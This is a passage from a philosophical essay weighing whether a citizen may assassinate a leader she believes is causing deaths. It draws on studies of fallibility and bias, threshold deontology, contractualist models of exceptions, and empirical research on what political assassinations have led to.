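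*How we twist political violence to self-defence* (Goldsworthy, 2026), which includes an interview with Zmigrod, reports that dogmatic people are unlikely to see themselves as endorsing violence, because they think of it as self-defence. A survey of 18,128 people in 58 countries, led by Jonas Kunst and Milan Obaidi, suggests that this justification appeals widely. *The two faces of extremism* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) reports that in 56 of the countries people were more willing to use violence to protect their group than to help it dominate others. Narcissistic and manipulative people were especially inclined towards protective violence, and the researchers suspect that calculating people exploit its apparent legitimacy.

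Romano and De Dreu (2026), in *Intentions poorly explain how and why people engage in offensive and defensive…*, object that the survey relied on what people said about themselves. In games played for money, people also spend more on defence than on attack, even when morality plays little part, so moral legitimacy may not be the explanation. They think moral reasons may come after the inclination to fight. They also point to an experiment across 51 countries in which participants misjudged how competitive foreigners were, and tended to spend more on defending themselves against groups that were actually less competitive. If people are this bad at judging who threatens them, a sincere belief that one is acting in defence is weak evidence that one is.

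Some of the evidence for self-serving beliefs is weaker. *Conveniently Upset* (Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2015) found that people who could take more money from someone else were more likely to believe that the other person was corrupt, even when they could win a prize for judging correctly. But *Upset but (almost) correct* (Verrina, 2023) repeated the study with more participants and a slightly different design, and did not find the effect; if anything, the bias was in the opposite direction.

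Researchers also disagree about whether better information reduces support for violence. Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans’ support for partisan violence*, argue that people support violence partly because they greatly exaggerate how violent the other side is. *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective* reports experiments with 2,846 people in which correcting other false beliefs about the rival party, such as how much it supports undemocratic practices, had no consistent effect on support for violence.

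None of these studies measured how often people wrongly conclude that they should kill somebody, so the 1 per cent in the earlier examples is still a guess. But even a moderate bias would make a large difference. If the errors follow a bell curve and partisanship shifts everyone's estimate by half a standard deviation in favour of killing, the share of unwarranted cases that people misjudge rises from 1 to about 3.4 per cent, and the chance that a convinced person is right falls from 9 to about 3 per cent.

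### The charge that utilitarianism invites abuse

Critics of utilitarianism often raise the abusability objection, which is that the theory is dangerous for people with unreliable judgement to believe. If good enough results can justify anything, anyone who wants to do something terrible need only persuade himself or others that the results will be good.

In *The abusability objection*, Chappell (2023) replies by distinguishing what ultimately matters from the norms it is wise to live by. If people who calculate the benefits of murder usually get them wrong, a utilitarian shouldn't decide by calculating them. She should normally follow ordinary moral rules, and sometimes commit to following one without exception, if every realistic alternative would turn out worse. Chappell also argues that the danger of believing a theory is no evidence that it is false. If a demon threatened to torture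 everyone for ever unless you agreed to be brainwashed out of your moral views, you should agree, whatever those views were.

This seems right as a defence of utilitarianism, and it makes Chappell's view similar to Yudkowsky's. Both want people to distrust a calculation that favours murder, and neither thinks the murder would be wrong if the calculation were certainly correct.

Chappell also separates whether to break a rule from how to treat someone who breaks it. Suppose torturing a suspect really is the only way to stop a nuclear bomb. The torture might be justified, but because claims that torture is necessary are so open to abuse, the law should still punish the torturer severely. He ought to be willing to go to prison to save millions of lives, and if he isn't, we have reason to doubt his motives.

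This test would expose an insincere assassin but would not stop a sincere one who is mistaken. Zmigrod and colleagues' finding about self-sacrifice suggests that the people most willing to accept punishment may include some of the least flexible thinkers. The citizen might readily accept a life sentence and still be one of the 999.

### When the stakes outweigh the doubt

If the citizen accepts all of this and puts her chance of being right at only 9 per cent, she may still have a case for killing the leader. People leave a building when the fire alarm goes off even if ten alarms out of eleven are false, because an unnecessary walk to the car park is a minor inconvenience and staying in a real fire could kill them.

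Let *q* be the chance that she is right, *G* the net good that the killing does if she is, and *H* the net harm that it does if she isn't. The killing has a positive expected value when

*qG* > (1 − *q*)*H*, or *G*/*H* > (1 − *q*)/*q*.

With 100 convinced people right for every 999 wrong, the right-hand side is 9.99. The killing is therefore worth the risk, by this standard, if the good it does when she is right is more than about ten times the harm it does when she is wrong. Suppose that a justified killing saves 5,000 lives and a mistaken one causes 50 deaths, including the leader's own and those in reprisals. She can then expect to save about 455 lives and cause about 45 deaths. Even if she trusted her judgement less, the killing would still meet this standard if a justified one saved enough additional lives.

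One reply is that the 5,000 is also her own estimate, and the people who believe the stakes are enormous will include those who have exaggerated them most. Suppose someone claims that a killing would save 5 million lives, a thousand times as many. If this were true in 1 case out of 20 million, but people still wrongly believed it in 1 case out of 100, the chance that he was right would be about 1 in 200,000. He could then expect to save 25 lives, against an expected loss of about 50, so his claim would make a worse case for killing than her claim of 5,000.

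This argument is a strong reply to anyone whose main evidence is his own alarm. But it works only if true cases become rare faster than the stakes rise, and if false beliefs don't become rare as well. Good public evidence can make mistakes so uncommon that very high stakes outweigh the remaining doubt. For example, when an army is already massacring the inhabitants of one town after another, nobody needs to rely on one person's private estimate.

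A different reply is that the harm done by a mistake grows with the stakes. If killing a leader could prevent a war, it could probably also start one. If a mistaken killing causes as many deaths as a justified one prevents, the ratio *G*/*H* is 1 whether the number is a hundred or a million, and someone with a 9 per cent chance of being right should never act. *The Rights Objection* makes a related point in defence of utilitarianism. An act that usually ends in disaster may occasionally turn out well, but the person considering it generally has no good reason to think that the usual danger is absent this time, so going ahead would be reckless.

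How far this helps depends on whether things can get much worse. In an ordinary democracy they can, so the citizen's figure of 50 lives for a mistaken killing looks much too low. But if a catastrophe were already certain to kill nearly everyone, a mistake about how to stop it could add very little harm, and the ratio would rise again.

Treating the citizen as choosing for everyone who reasons as she does doesn't by itself change the answer. If she may kill on a 9 per cent chance of being right, so may the other 1,098 people who are equally convinced. With the original figures, the 100 justified killings save 500,000 lives and the 999 mistaken ones lead to about 50,000 deaths, so the policy as a whole saves about 450,000 lives.

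The calculation changes if the killings together do damage that none of them would do alone. Leaders would live behind guards, parties would arm themselves, and the losers of an election would have no reason to wait for the next one. If these effects caused more than 450,000 deaths, a policy of killing on such odds would do more harm than good, even though each killing seemed to do more good than harm. But this reply now depends on what happens when people can't rely on one another, which is the concern of the cooperation argument, and no longer on the citizen probably being wrong.

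### Why doubt does not add up to a constraint

The arguments from fallibility imply only that we can seldom know when breaking a constraint would do more good than keeping it, not that breaking it would still be wrong if we did know. They therefore weaken as the evidence improves, and would not apply to someone who was certain to be right. Bostrom and colleagues accept that a rule consequentialist could treat their rules of deference as genuine moral principles, but on other theories these rules are only guidelines that help people do what they already have reason to do.

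Fallibility also doesn't explain what is special about killing. The leader relies on his own judgement when he cuts the health programme. His mistake, if he makes one, may lead to thousands of deaths, and partisanship may have distorted his reasoning as much as the citizen's. If the only objection to the citizen's plan to kill him were that it rested on a doubtful estimate, the same objection would apply to his budget. But most people think that he should be cautious about the budget and that she should not kill him, which are different kinds of demand.

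Allowing for one's own error can even conflict with obeying a moral constraint. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also applies when any one person can prevent something that needs everyone's help, as when a single permanent member of the United Nations Security Council vetoes a resolution. The person who refuses may be the one who most underestimates the benefit. Suppose five officers guard the leader, and a plot to kill him can succeed only if all five take part. Four have concluded that his death would be for the best, and the fifth disagrees. If the fifth considers only how likely he is to be wrong, he should lean towards joining the others. But if he accepts a constraint against killing, he can still refuse while admitting that their estimate is probably better than his.

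## How moderate deontology sets a threshold

The officer's refusal to join the plot becomes harder to defend as the stakes grow. In *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, Johnson (2019) describes Janik, who discovers that nuclear devices are about to kill everyone from Washington to Boston. He can stop them only by using a detonator hidden inside an innocent bystander, and he would have to kill the bystander to get it out. An absolutist has to say that Janik should not kill the bystander.

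Most deontologists find this impossible to accept. Thomas Nagel took absolutism very seriously in his essay *War and Massacre* (1972), but *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (Cook, 2017) notes that he would keep its restrictions only until the case for breaking them was "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". Nagel gave the deaths of fifty innocent people as an example of an evil that might be large enough to justify killing one. Robert Nozick, who had left the question open in his footnote on catastrophic moral horror, later said he hadn't imagined the change from wrong to permissible as smooth. *Deontology and the Arbitrary* (Ellis, 1992) quotes him comparing it to catastrophe theory, the mathematics of sudden jumps.

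The legal philosopher Michael Moore called himself a "threshold deontologist" in a 1989 article on torture. As Larry Alexander explains in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), this means that you may not torture or kill an innocent person to save two or three others from the same fate, but if the number is large enough you may, and perhaps must. Moore set this threshold very high. He thought that almost none, and perhaps none, of the real decisions Israeli security interrogators faced would involve high enough stakes to justify torturing the innocent.

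Most of us accept thresholds for lesser rights, such as the owner's right to the drug in Thomson's locked box. Moderates think the right not to be killed also has a threshold, but a far higher one.

### The view as an inequality

Let *H* be the harm that an act would avert, and let *s* be the seriousness of the infringement. Moderate deontologists hold that the act is permissible only if

*H* > *T*(*s*),

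where the threshold *T* rises with *s*. If we measure harm in lives, a simple consequentialist sets the threshold for killing one person at 1, Nagel's example puts it at about 50, and an absolutist in effect makes it infinite. The inequality is necessary but not sufficient. Janik may not kill the bystander if he could disarm the devices by cutting a wire.

Moore compared the threshold to the top of a dam, an image he credited to the philosopher Joseph Raz. Water can rise a long way behind a dam before any spills over. If the threshold is 50 lives, you may not kill one person to save two, or even to save 40.

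Most moderates let the threshold vary with the act, because no single threshold suits every constraint. If the threshold were always 1,000 lives, you couldn't tell a lie to save 999 people, and if it were low enough to let you lie to save one person, it would also let you kill one to save two. As Samantha Brennan put it in *Thresholds for Rights* (1995), much less must be at stake to justify punching someone on the nose than to justify killing him.

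The threshold should presumably rise with the number of victims too, and this raises a problem in a case of Larry Alexander's. Suppose it takes 100 lives to justify torturing one innocent person. A terrorist has hidden a bomb and 100 hostages, and the police are holding his innocent brother and sister. They aren't sure that torturing one would make him talk, so they torture both, and he talks. Saving 100 lives would justify torturing one of them but not both, so it is hard to say whose rights the police violated.

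They probably violated both siblings' rights, because they carried out a single plan with two victims. But suppose they had first tortured the brother without success. A hundred lives would still have been at stake, and the inequality would seem to permit torturing the sister too. To rule this out, a moderate has to assess whole plans as well as the separate acts within them.

### The thousandth person

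Suppose killing an innocent person becomes permissible once it would save 1,000 lives. If 999 people are in danger, you must let them all die. If one more person wanders into danger, you may kill the innocent person and save everyone else. So putting an extra life at risk can reduce the number of deaths from 999 to 1. The thousandth person matters no more than any of the others, so it is hard to see why his arrival should make the killing permissible when the hundredth person's did not.

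Larry Alexander illustrates the difficulty with two more cases, again with a threshold of 100 lives for torture. In one, a terrorist has hidden 100 hostages in different places, each with a bomb. The police torture his innocent mother on live television until he reveals the location of one hostage. Only 99 people are now in danger, so it seems that the police must stop, having tortured a woman to save one person. Cook replies that they should continue, because the torture is justified by the 100 people the whole process will save. But he accepts that if the terrorist stopped talking after revealing fifty locations, the torture would never have been permissible. The police therefore can't know whether they are acting permissibly until it is over.

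In the other case there are only 99 hostages. A man in a wheelchair is near enough to the bomb to risk injury but not death. The police trick him into moving closer, so that 100 people will die if it explodes and they may now torture the mother. Everyone survives, and the man is better off than if the police had left him alone. Cook argues that they still wronged him, because they used him as a means to making the torture permissible. That seems right, but a threshold still gives anyone who wants to do something terrible a reason to put more people at risk until the act is permitted.

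Ellis turns the worry about arbitrariness into a set of four claims that cannot all be true:

- There is some number of lives at which killing one person becomes right.
- Nobody can specify that number without being arbitrary.
- That number marks the difference between right and wrong.
- The difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

Defenders of a threshold most often answer the charge of arbitrariness by denying that there is an exact number, just as no exact number of hairs separates a bald man from a hairy one. Ellis grants this. He says we can always imagine a case between killing someone to save 56 people and killing someone to save 57, such as killing someone to save 56 people and the manuscript of a good novel. But vagueness doesn't remove the arbitrariness. Red shades into orange without a sharp boundary, yet we know the change doesn't happen among the blues. We have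 no comparable reason to say that killing becomes right somewhere between 50 and 60 lives rather than between 7 and 20. Nor does it help to say that a wise person would judge correctly, unless she has some basis for her judgement.

He traces the problem to the deontologists' view that killing is wrong in itself, whatever it leads to, which makes it unclear how any quantity of good results could equal its wrongness. Speed limits don't raise this problem. If you drive too fast along an empty road to get a heart-attack patient to hospital, people may disagree about whether you were justified, but they know what to consider, because speed limits and your journey serve the same purpose of protecting life and limb.

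Cook proposes a range in which killing might be optional when between 50 and 100 lives are at stake, and obligatory when there are more. He would find the two boundaries by averaging people's considered judgements within each culture. Ellis had already objected that agreement can't settle the question, because a person must be able to criticise the morality of her own group. Larry Alexander wrote elsewhere that even if almost everyone agreed on 56, he would want to know why. Cook replies that moderate deontology is only meant to organise common sense, so it needs no deeper explanation. That reply offers little justification to a person killed in a culture whose common sense sets the threshold at three lives.

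Brennan tried instead to settle which harms count towards the total. On her account, each person who benefits must have some minimum at stake, and at least one of them must have as much at stake as the victim. This explains why you may not kill someone to prevent any number of minor headaches. But suppose that cutting off one person's arm would save a million people's thumbs. Cook points out that Brennan must forbid this, since none of the million would lose as much as an arm. As with the thousandth person, adding just one person who would lose an arm may suddenly make all the thumbs count.

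Johnson argues that a deontologist should accept a threshold because respect for persons requires us not only to leave people alone but also to acknowledge those our choices affect. On her view, Janik can't sincerely claim to have taken millions of people into account if no number of them could have changed his decision. An absolutist could reply that they *would* change his decision whenever he could save them without killing. Johnson does not claim to say where the threshold lies.

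Johnson is more convincing about what remains of the constraint once the threshold has been crossed. A rich woman who saves 10,000 lives by giving away a million dollars can be delighted. If Janik killed the bystander to save 10,000 lives and felt the same delight, we would worry about him. Johnson thinks he should feel what the philosopher Stephen de Wijze calls tragic remorse, a mixture of guilt, anguish and pride in having done what he had to. This is her answer to Larry Alexander's complaint that moderates turn people into resources for others as soon as the threshold is reached. It only partly answers him, because Janik could feel deep remorse about killing the bystander and still have used her as a resource.

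Saul Smilansky, in *Can Deontologists Be Moderate?* (2003), doubts that moderate deontology deserves its name. Suppose terrorists will destroy a city unless the authorities punish an innocent man. Smilansky allows that punishing him might be the right decision, but says that nobody could make it *as a deontologist*. A person who sometimes puts constraints first and sometimes consequences has a "half-and-half" position and should call himself a pluralist. Cook replies that the halves are very unequal, since Nagel's figure gives the constraint something like fifty times the weight. This is mostly a dispute about words, but Smilansky's description does show the difficulty. If there are two independent kinds of moral reason, we need a way to weigh one against the other, and neither kind supplies it.

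### The absolutist's case

An absolutist doesn't have to decide how much good would justify breaking a constraint, and nobody can get around his rule by tricking a man in a wheelchair. He is also hard to blackmail. In Ellis's main example, terrorists threaten to blow up a plane with 400 people on board unless you murder someone. If they know you would kill one person to save 400, they know what threat to make, but they have much less reason to hijack the plane if they know you would never do it. So absolutism may protect people better than a rule with exceptions, even judged by its effects.

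Absolutism has also had some practical influence. In 2005 Germany passed a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner if the hijackers meant to use it as a weapon. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the provision down in 2006. It held that the state would treat innocent passengers as mere objects in an operation to save others, and it doubted that officials would know enough about what was happening on board.

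Another objection, about character, comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who wrote in 1958 that someone who thinks in advance that it might be right to have an innocent man executed "shows a corrupt mind". The envelope game gives a milder reason to be wary of anyone willing to look at the stakes. And since moderates like Moore forbid killing in nearly every real case, an absolutist may wonder what they gain by allowing exceptions.

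Moderate deontologists gain an acceptable answer about Janik. The argument from blackmail doesn't apply to him, because whoever planted the devices isn't asking for anything and will kill the people of several cities whatever Janik's policy is. The bystander's death also won't encourage others to make threats. The absolutist can still say that killing the bystander would treat her as an object, but he has to add that avoiding this matters more than the lives of everyone from Washington to Boston. Few people who accept constraints believe that.

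### A 10 per cent chance of saving 20,000 lives

The discussion so far has assumed that the killer knows what the killing will achieve. Now suppose that the threshold is 1,000 lives and that killing an innocent person has a 10 per cent chance of saving 20,000. If the threshold applies to the expected number of lives saved, the killing is permissible, because that number is 2,000. If it applies to the harm actually averted, the killing is permissible one time in ten, and nobody can tell beforehand which time that is. If the benefits must be "extremely certain", as Nagel said, the killing is not permissible at all.

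In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar distinguishes two kinds of permissibility that are easily confused in this case. An act is objectively permissible if it is permissible given all the facts, and subjectively permissible if it is permissible given the agent's imperfect information. For example, Australian firefighters sometimes burn off undergrowth to prevent worse fires later. If the wind is going to change and carry the flames into a town, lighting the fire is objectively wrong, but it may be subjectively permissible if the firefighters had no reason to expect the change. Someone deciding whether to kill needs guidance about subjective permissibility.

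The most familiar argument for multiplying benefits by their chances is that people who do so achieve more on average in the long run. Lazar thinks a deontologist can't use this argument, because it defends the present choice by its contribution to a good total. The case above supports him. If 100 people take the gamble, we should expect ten of them to succeed and save 200,000 lives, while the other ninety each kill an innocent person for nothing. The number of lives saved in total does little to justify what any one of the ninety did.

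Multiplying the number of lives by the probability of saving them also makes the threshold easy to cross. A one-in-a-million chance of saving two billion people would count as saving 2,000 lives. Anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster, and can't rule it out, would be permitted to kill to prevent it.

A moderate might therefore add a minimum probability of success, perhaps 90 per cent. In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach discusses the trouble with such cut-offs for absolutists, who must decide what risks of wrongdoing to allow. Forbidding any risk of killing an innocent person would rule out driving a car, while forbidding only certain killing would rule out almost nothing, since we are never quite certain. Suppose they instead forbid any risk above 5 per cent. A person may then run a 1 per cent risk each week, but the combined risk passes 5 per cent in the sixth week and reaches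 about 41 per cent by the end of a year. The rule permits every step in a course of action that it forbids as a whole, just as the police seemed free to torture the brother and then the sister. Lee-Stronach proves that theories which judge each act in isolation can't avoid this problem without giving up some other plausible requirement, though theories that compare an act with its alternatives can do better.

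Pruss (2022), in *Another thought on consequentializing deontology*, argues that people would be far too timid if they instead gave each infringement a very large negative value and multiplied that by its probability. Suppose you may not break a constraint even to save a million lives, so that breaking it counts as worse than a million deaths. You can save 10,000 people by doing something that has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the constraint. That risk counts as worse than 10,000 deaths, so you must let them die, which hardly anyone would accept. Pruss suggests that constraints forbid us to set our will against a basic good such as an innocent life, and that someone who takes a small risk isn't doing so.

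A finite threshold makes the problem milder but doesn't remove it. If it takes 1,000 lives to justify a certain killing, a proportionate rule would require ten lives to justify a 1 per cent risk of one. A lifeboat crew could not then run a 1 per cent risk of hitting a swimmer in order to reach five drowning people. (It may matter that the swimmer's death would be a side effect and not the means of rescue.)

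For deliberate killing, requiring a high minimum probability still seems better than multiplying probability by stakes. The minimum's inconsistencies appear when people take the same risk repeatedly, and emergencies that justify killing innocent people ought to be too rare for that. But a fixed minimum of 90 per cent would stop Janik from acting on an 80 per cent chance of saving the cities, which looks too strict. If we lower the minimum as the stakes rise, imagined disasters regain some of their power to justify killing. Nobody seems to have a satisfying formula for this.

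### The threshold that cooperation would choose

The speed limit suggests how we might improve the cooperation argument. If the rule against killing aims to keep people safe from one another's private calculations, we can ask whether a given exception would advance or defeat that aim. Ellis ends with a proposal along these lines, which he calls the Legal Model, to treat moral requirements as continuous with the law and as having the same aims. A legislature that needs a cut-off uses the aim of the law to find a reasonable range, then picks a point within it arbitrarily. For example, it would be absurd to set the voting age at 5 or 50, but nobody has to prove that 18 is better than 19.

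This gives Cook's averages a better use than his own. If people need a line that everyone expects everyone else to respect, the fact that most of them already accept a certain line is a good reason to keep it. A survey is an odd way to discover thresholds if they are supposed to be truths about the weight of a life.

The aim of protecting cooperation rules out a low threshold. If saving five lives were enough, every healthy patient would have reason to fear his surgeon. The same aim counts against an infinite threshold, since a rule that lets a whole society perish does nothing for cooperation among its members. Brad Hooker reaches a similar conclusion from rule consequentialism. His ideal code includes a rule to prevent disaster, which takes priority over the rules against killing, lying and breaking promises. People could accept such a code without losing much confidence in one another,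 because real disasters are rare and most people would want others to break a promise to avert one. The code's weak point is that people can disagree about what counts as a disaster. The citizen thinks several thousand deaths from a cut to the health programme would be one, and if she may decide that for herself, the code gives the leader little protection.

Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) sets a more specific threshold. Walzer holds that armies must never deliberately attack civilians except in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he borrows from Churchill. The danger must be imminent and of an exceptional kind, such as the destruction or enslavement of a whole people. Ordinary military defeat isn't enough. Walzer thought that Britain might have met this standard when it stood almost alone against Nazi Germany and could strike back only by bombing German cities. By the middle of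 1942 Britain had powerful allies, but the people who had declared the exception also decided when it was over, and they continued the bombing for nearly three more years. Most of the German civilians it killed died after the emergency had passed.

### Promises that bend at the extremes

Nissan-Rozen, Nisan and Nisan (2026), in *A contractualist approach to threshold deontology*, derive a threshold from the strategic position of the parties. Their example is a government that promises low taxes to oil companies. When the price of oil rose from about $20 a barrel in 1999 to more than $100 in 2008, over 30 countries revised their contracts or tax rules. Britain raised a special tax on its producers from 10 to 20 per cent and later to 32. Israel more than doubled the state's share of gas profits after a large discovery in 2009. The game theorist Robert Aumann protested that changing the rules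 during the game was immoral and would damage trust. The companies fought the change and lost, but kept investing.

In the model, a government and a firm play repeated rounds. If taxes are low and the firm works hard, each gets 3. The government could get 4 by taxing a hard-working firm heavily, but a firm that expects heavy taxes stops exploring, and then each gets only 1. Before each round, both players see a random number *x*, averaging 1, that multiplies all the payoffs in that round. Each player gives the next round 0.9 times the weight of the present one.

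If *x* never exceeds 18, the threat of losing the firm's cooperation is enough to keep taxes low in every round. If *x* can be much larger, the threat fails in the extreme rounds, just as a single exceptional round could break up a long partnership in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Nissan-Rozen and colleagues prove that no arrangement can keep taxes low when *x* is above 27. But the players can do almost as well by promising to cooperate only when *x* is at or below some threshold. They defect when it is above the threshold, and don't hold the defection against each other afterwards.

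Such a promise is stable only for some thresholds. In the main example, where larger values of *x* are exponentially less likely, it works for any threshold between about 0.12 and 17.99. At the top of this range, each player averages 2.9999 a round, hardly less than the 3 they would get from a promise without exceptions. At the bottom, each averages 1.013, because nearly nine rounds in ten count as exceptions and almost no cooperation remains. Strategic considerations therefore narrow the threshold to a range, as Ellis's Legal Model requires, and the higher payoffs are a good reason to choose the top of it. Nissan-Rozen and colleagues recommend norms as close as possible to exceptionless ones.

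The paper also concludes that a government does no wrong by breaking its promise in an extreme case, because no rational firm could have taken the promise to cover such cases. This moral conclusion is less secure than the mathematics. The model shows that a government which cares only about its own payoff will break the promise, but not that it is morally permitted to. To reach that conclusion, the paper assumes that a society's norms bind its members only if most people are actually willing to keep them, and it applies this assumption mainly to conflicts that other moral principles leave unresolved. Conflicts over the rule against killing the innocent may not be among those. Killing someone also differs from overtaxing a firm because the victim can't come back in the next round.

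### What an exception must be like

Even so, the model is useful for seeing when an exception can leave trust intact. It suggests four conditions.

**Everyone can check that the case is exceptional.** The firm forgives high taxes in a boom because it can read the price of oil in the newspaper. If only the government could see *x*, it would always gain by announcing that the round was extreme, since it would collect 4 instead of 3 without penalty. The firm would soon stop believing these announcements, and the limited promise would collapse.

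**Exceptions are rare.** People tolerate them for the sake of the ordinary rounds of cooperation, so there must be many of those rounds. This rules out any exception that a normal political dispute could trigger, such as a dispute over health spending. Democratic governments set that spending every year, and some of their decisions lead to deaths.

**Nothing milder would work.** In the model, each side gets *x* instead of 3*x* in an exceptional round, so the players lose something each time they use the exception and should use it only when they have to. With killing, the loss is a life and the fear that follows. If a court, an election or an evacuation could avert the harm, permission to kill only adds to the danger.

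**The interested party doesn't decide alone.** The players in the model need no referee, because both can see the number *x*. What a killing would achieve is never that clear, so somebody has to judge it. The police in the wheelchair case could create the emergency they wanted, and Britain's leaders could prolong theirs. A second, independent judge also makes a mistake much less likely. The citizen isn't selfish, but she is still an interested party because she is on one side of the dispute she proposes to settle.

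The conditions don't set a threshold number of lives, and some cases remain hard. The German airliner would have met them fairly well, since radar can follow a plane, such hijackings are very rare, and the law made force a last resort on a minister's order, but nobody could check what the hijackers intended. Janik meets the first three easily, and he should telephone someone if he has time. Forgiving him for killing the bystander would not make people in his society fear their neighbours.

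The citizen's plan fails on every count. Her forecast of several thousand deaths depends on a chain of estimates that the leader's supporters dispute. She has lawful ways to oppose the cut, and she has consulted nobody. Her plan would still fail if she believed that the cut would kill a million people. The inequality compares the threshold with the harm that a killing would avert, and her belief is at best evidence of that harm. A reasonable belief may make her less blameworthy. But other people can't see how well founded it is, and a rule that gave way to beliefs about large harms would make them no safer than one that gave way to beliefs about small harms.

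She might still be right. Suppose a million people really will die unless the leader dies, and only she is in a position to know it. Most moderates would have to say that the killing is objectively permissible, at least if the threshold is anywhere near Nagel's. But an exception suited to people who must rely on one another would not cover her, and if she kept the rule, a million people would die. A defender of the cooperation argument has to accept those deaths for the sake of a rule that everyone can keep.

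The argument gives much less reason to refuse when a catastrophe is clearly visible and nothing else will stop it. The most likely example is killing a ruler who is openly massacring his subjects, and he, unlike Janik's bystander, is not innocent.

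## What political assassinations have done

The citizen expects the leader's death to save the health programme. According to the cooperation argument, democratic politics would break down if people like her felt free to kill. Both predictions can be tested against past assassinations, though there are too few cases to test them well.

Comparing countries before and after a leader's assassination doesn't by itself show what the killing caused, because assassins tend to strike in countries that are already unstable. Binghamton University's *Assassination of political leaders connected to increase in social conflict* (2025) describes research on national leaders over the past 200 years, which found that a rise in social conflict makes an assassination more likely. If riots follow an assassination, the killing may have caused them, or the same anger may have led to both.

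### Hits and near misses

On 8 November 1939 Hitler finished a speech in a Munich beer hall earlier than planned, because fog had forced him to return to Berlin by train. Thirteen minutes after he left, a bomb exploded behind the speaker's platform, killing eight people. Georg Elser, a carpenter, had spent weeks hiding it in a pillar.

In *Hit or Miss*, Jones and Olken (2009) used luck of this kind as a natural experiment. They collected data on 298 attempts on the lives of national leaders from 1875 to 2004, 59 of which killed the leader, and compared what happened next in countries where the attempt succeeded and countries where it failed. Both groups had seen an attempt, so they had probably been through similar troubles. If chance mostly decided which leaders died, any later difference between the groups is an effect of the death. Jones and Olken concentrated on attempts in which the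 attacker used the weapon, since whether a plot gets past the planning stage may depend more on the police than on luck.

Jones and Olken found that a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the year after an autocrat was assassinated than in the year after a failed attempt, and on average the change lasted. They found no clear change in a country's institutions after the assassination of a democratic leader. Assassinations also tended to intensify small conflicts already under way. They found little sign that assassinations started new wars, and some weaker evidence that they ended large ones sooner.

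Thirteen points is a large effect for a single death, but it leaves most cases unchanged. If killing an autocrat never prevented a move towards democracy, it would make the difference about 13 times in 100. And the comparison is between killing an autocrat and trying to kill him and failing, whereas someone deciding whether to make the attempt needs to compare it with leaving him alone. Suppose that a failed attempt makes a regime more repressive and lowers the chance of a move towards democracy by *x* points. A successful one then raises it by only 13 − *x*. Since about one attempt in five succeeds, the average effect of trying is

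0.2(13 − *x*) − 0.8*x* = 2.6 − *x*.

If a failed attempt to assassinate an autocrat lowers the chance of democracy by more than 2.6 points, attempts overall lower that chance, even though successful ones raise it.

These data don't include the most notorious assassination of the period, the 1914 murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, which set off the First World War. He was left out because he was heir to the Austrian throne and not yet a national leader.

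### Succession and unrest

A country's rules for replacing its leader seem to make a great difference to how much an assassination destabilises it, because rivals have less to fight about when everyone knows who takes over. In *The Political Consequences of Assassination*, Iqbal and Zorn (2008) examined how every assassination of a head of state between 1952 and 1997 affected unrest, instability and civil war. Their data cover 157 countries year by year, according to Oxford University Press' *Codebook for democratic instability data*. They found that assassinations were most destabilising in countries where succession was informal and unregulated.

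*The Rationale of Political Assassinations* (Perliger, 2015) uses a broader data set, which includes ministers, legislators, diplomats and opposition leaders as well as heads of state. Perliger's data set for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point covers 758 attacks between 1946 and early 2013, which killed 954 people, according to the center's *The Causes and Impact of Political Assassinations*.

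Perliger's summary contradicts his own figures on the killing of heads of state. In the summary, he reports that such a killing tends to make a country less democratic and more violent. But in his figures, the average democracy score, on a common scale from −10 to 10, rises from −1.74 in the first year after the killing to −0.83 in the fifth. An index of domestic conflict falls from 3,039 in the year of the killing to 1,954 two years later. In the body of the study, Perliger accepts this and calls the killing of a head of state "a tranquilizer of a conflict".

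Neither version is reliable, because Perliger doesn't compare successful assassinations with failed attempts. If assassins strike when conflict is at its worst, we should expect it to subside afterwards whether or not they succeed. Similarly, people tend to see a doctor when they feel worst, and many would have felt better the next week anyway.

His description of the killers and their victims is more useful. Militant groups carried out most killings of government officials, but ruling elites or their proxies were behind most killings of opposition leaders. Opposition leaders made up 18 per cent of targets, slightly more than heads of state. The ban on assassination also protects people like the citizen from those in power, who are usually better able to kill, though she may think of it as protecting them from people like her.

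### Whether assassins get what they want

None of these studies measures whether killing a leader changes a particular policy in the way the killer intended, which is what the citizen cares about most. We have only individual cases as evidence on that question, and their outcomes differ.

Some assassins achieved the opposite of what they wanted. The Russian revolutionaries who killed Tsar Alexander II in 1881 hoped to bring down the autocracy. That same morning he had approved a plan to let elected representatives advise on new laws. His son dropped the plan, strengthened the police and ruled more harshly. In the United States, President Kennedy's civil rights bill was stuck in Congress when he was shot in 1963. Five days later his successor, Lyndon Johnson, told Congress that passing it would be the best way to honour Kennedy's memory, and it became law the next year. This should worry the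 citizen, who is counting on the deputy to keep the health programme. A deputy who takes office after an assassination may feel bound to carry out the dead leader's budget.

Other assassins have come closer to achieving their aims. A Jewish extremist killed the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995 to stop the peace process with the Palestinians, and the process later collapsed. Perliger thinks the murder clearly altered its course, and Bill Clinton speculated that there would have been peace within three years if Rabin had lived. They may be right, but Rabin's successor lost the next election by about one percentage point after a series of suicide bombings, and the bombings could easily have decided the election even without the assassination.

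It would be wrong to tell the citizen that political murder never works. The man who killed Shinzo Abe, a former prime minister of Japan, in 2022 blamed the Unification Church for his family's financial ruin and believed that Abe had supported it. The murder drew attention to the church's links with politicians. By the end of the year parliament had restricted how such groups could solicit donations, and in 2025 a court ordered the church to dissolve. The assassin, acting alone in a very stable democracy, got much of what he wanted.

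### Revenge and imitation

An assassination that achieves its aim may still do harm by encouraging more assassinations. Between 1894 and 1901 anarchists killed a president of France, a prime minister of Spain, an empress of Austria, a king of Italy and a president of the United States. Several of the killings were acts of revenge. The man who stabbed the French president was avenging anarchists whom France had executed, and the man who shot the Italian king was avenging protesters whom soldiers had killed in Milan. President McKinley's assassin had followed the Italian case in the newspapers and acted in the same spirit a year later.

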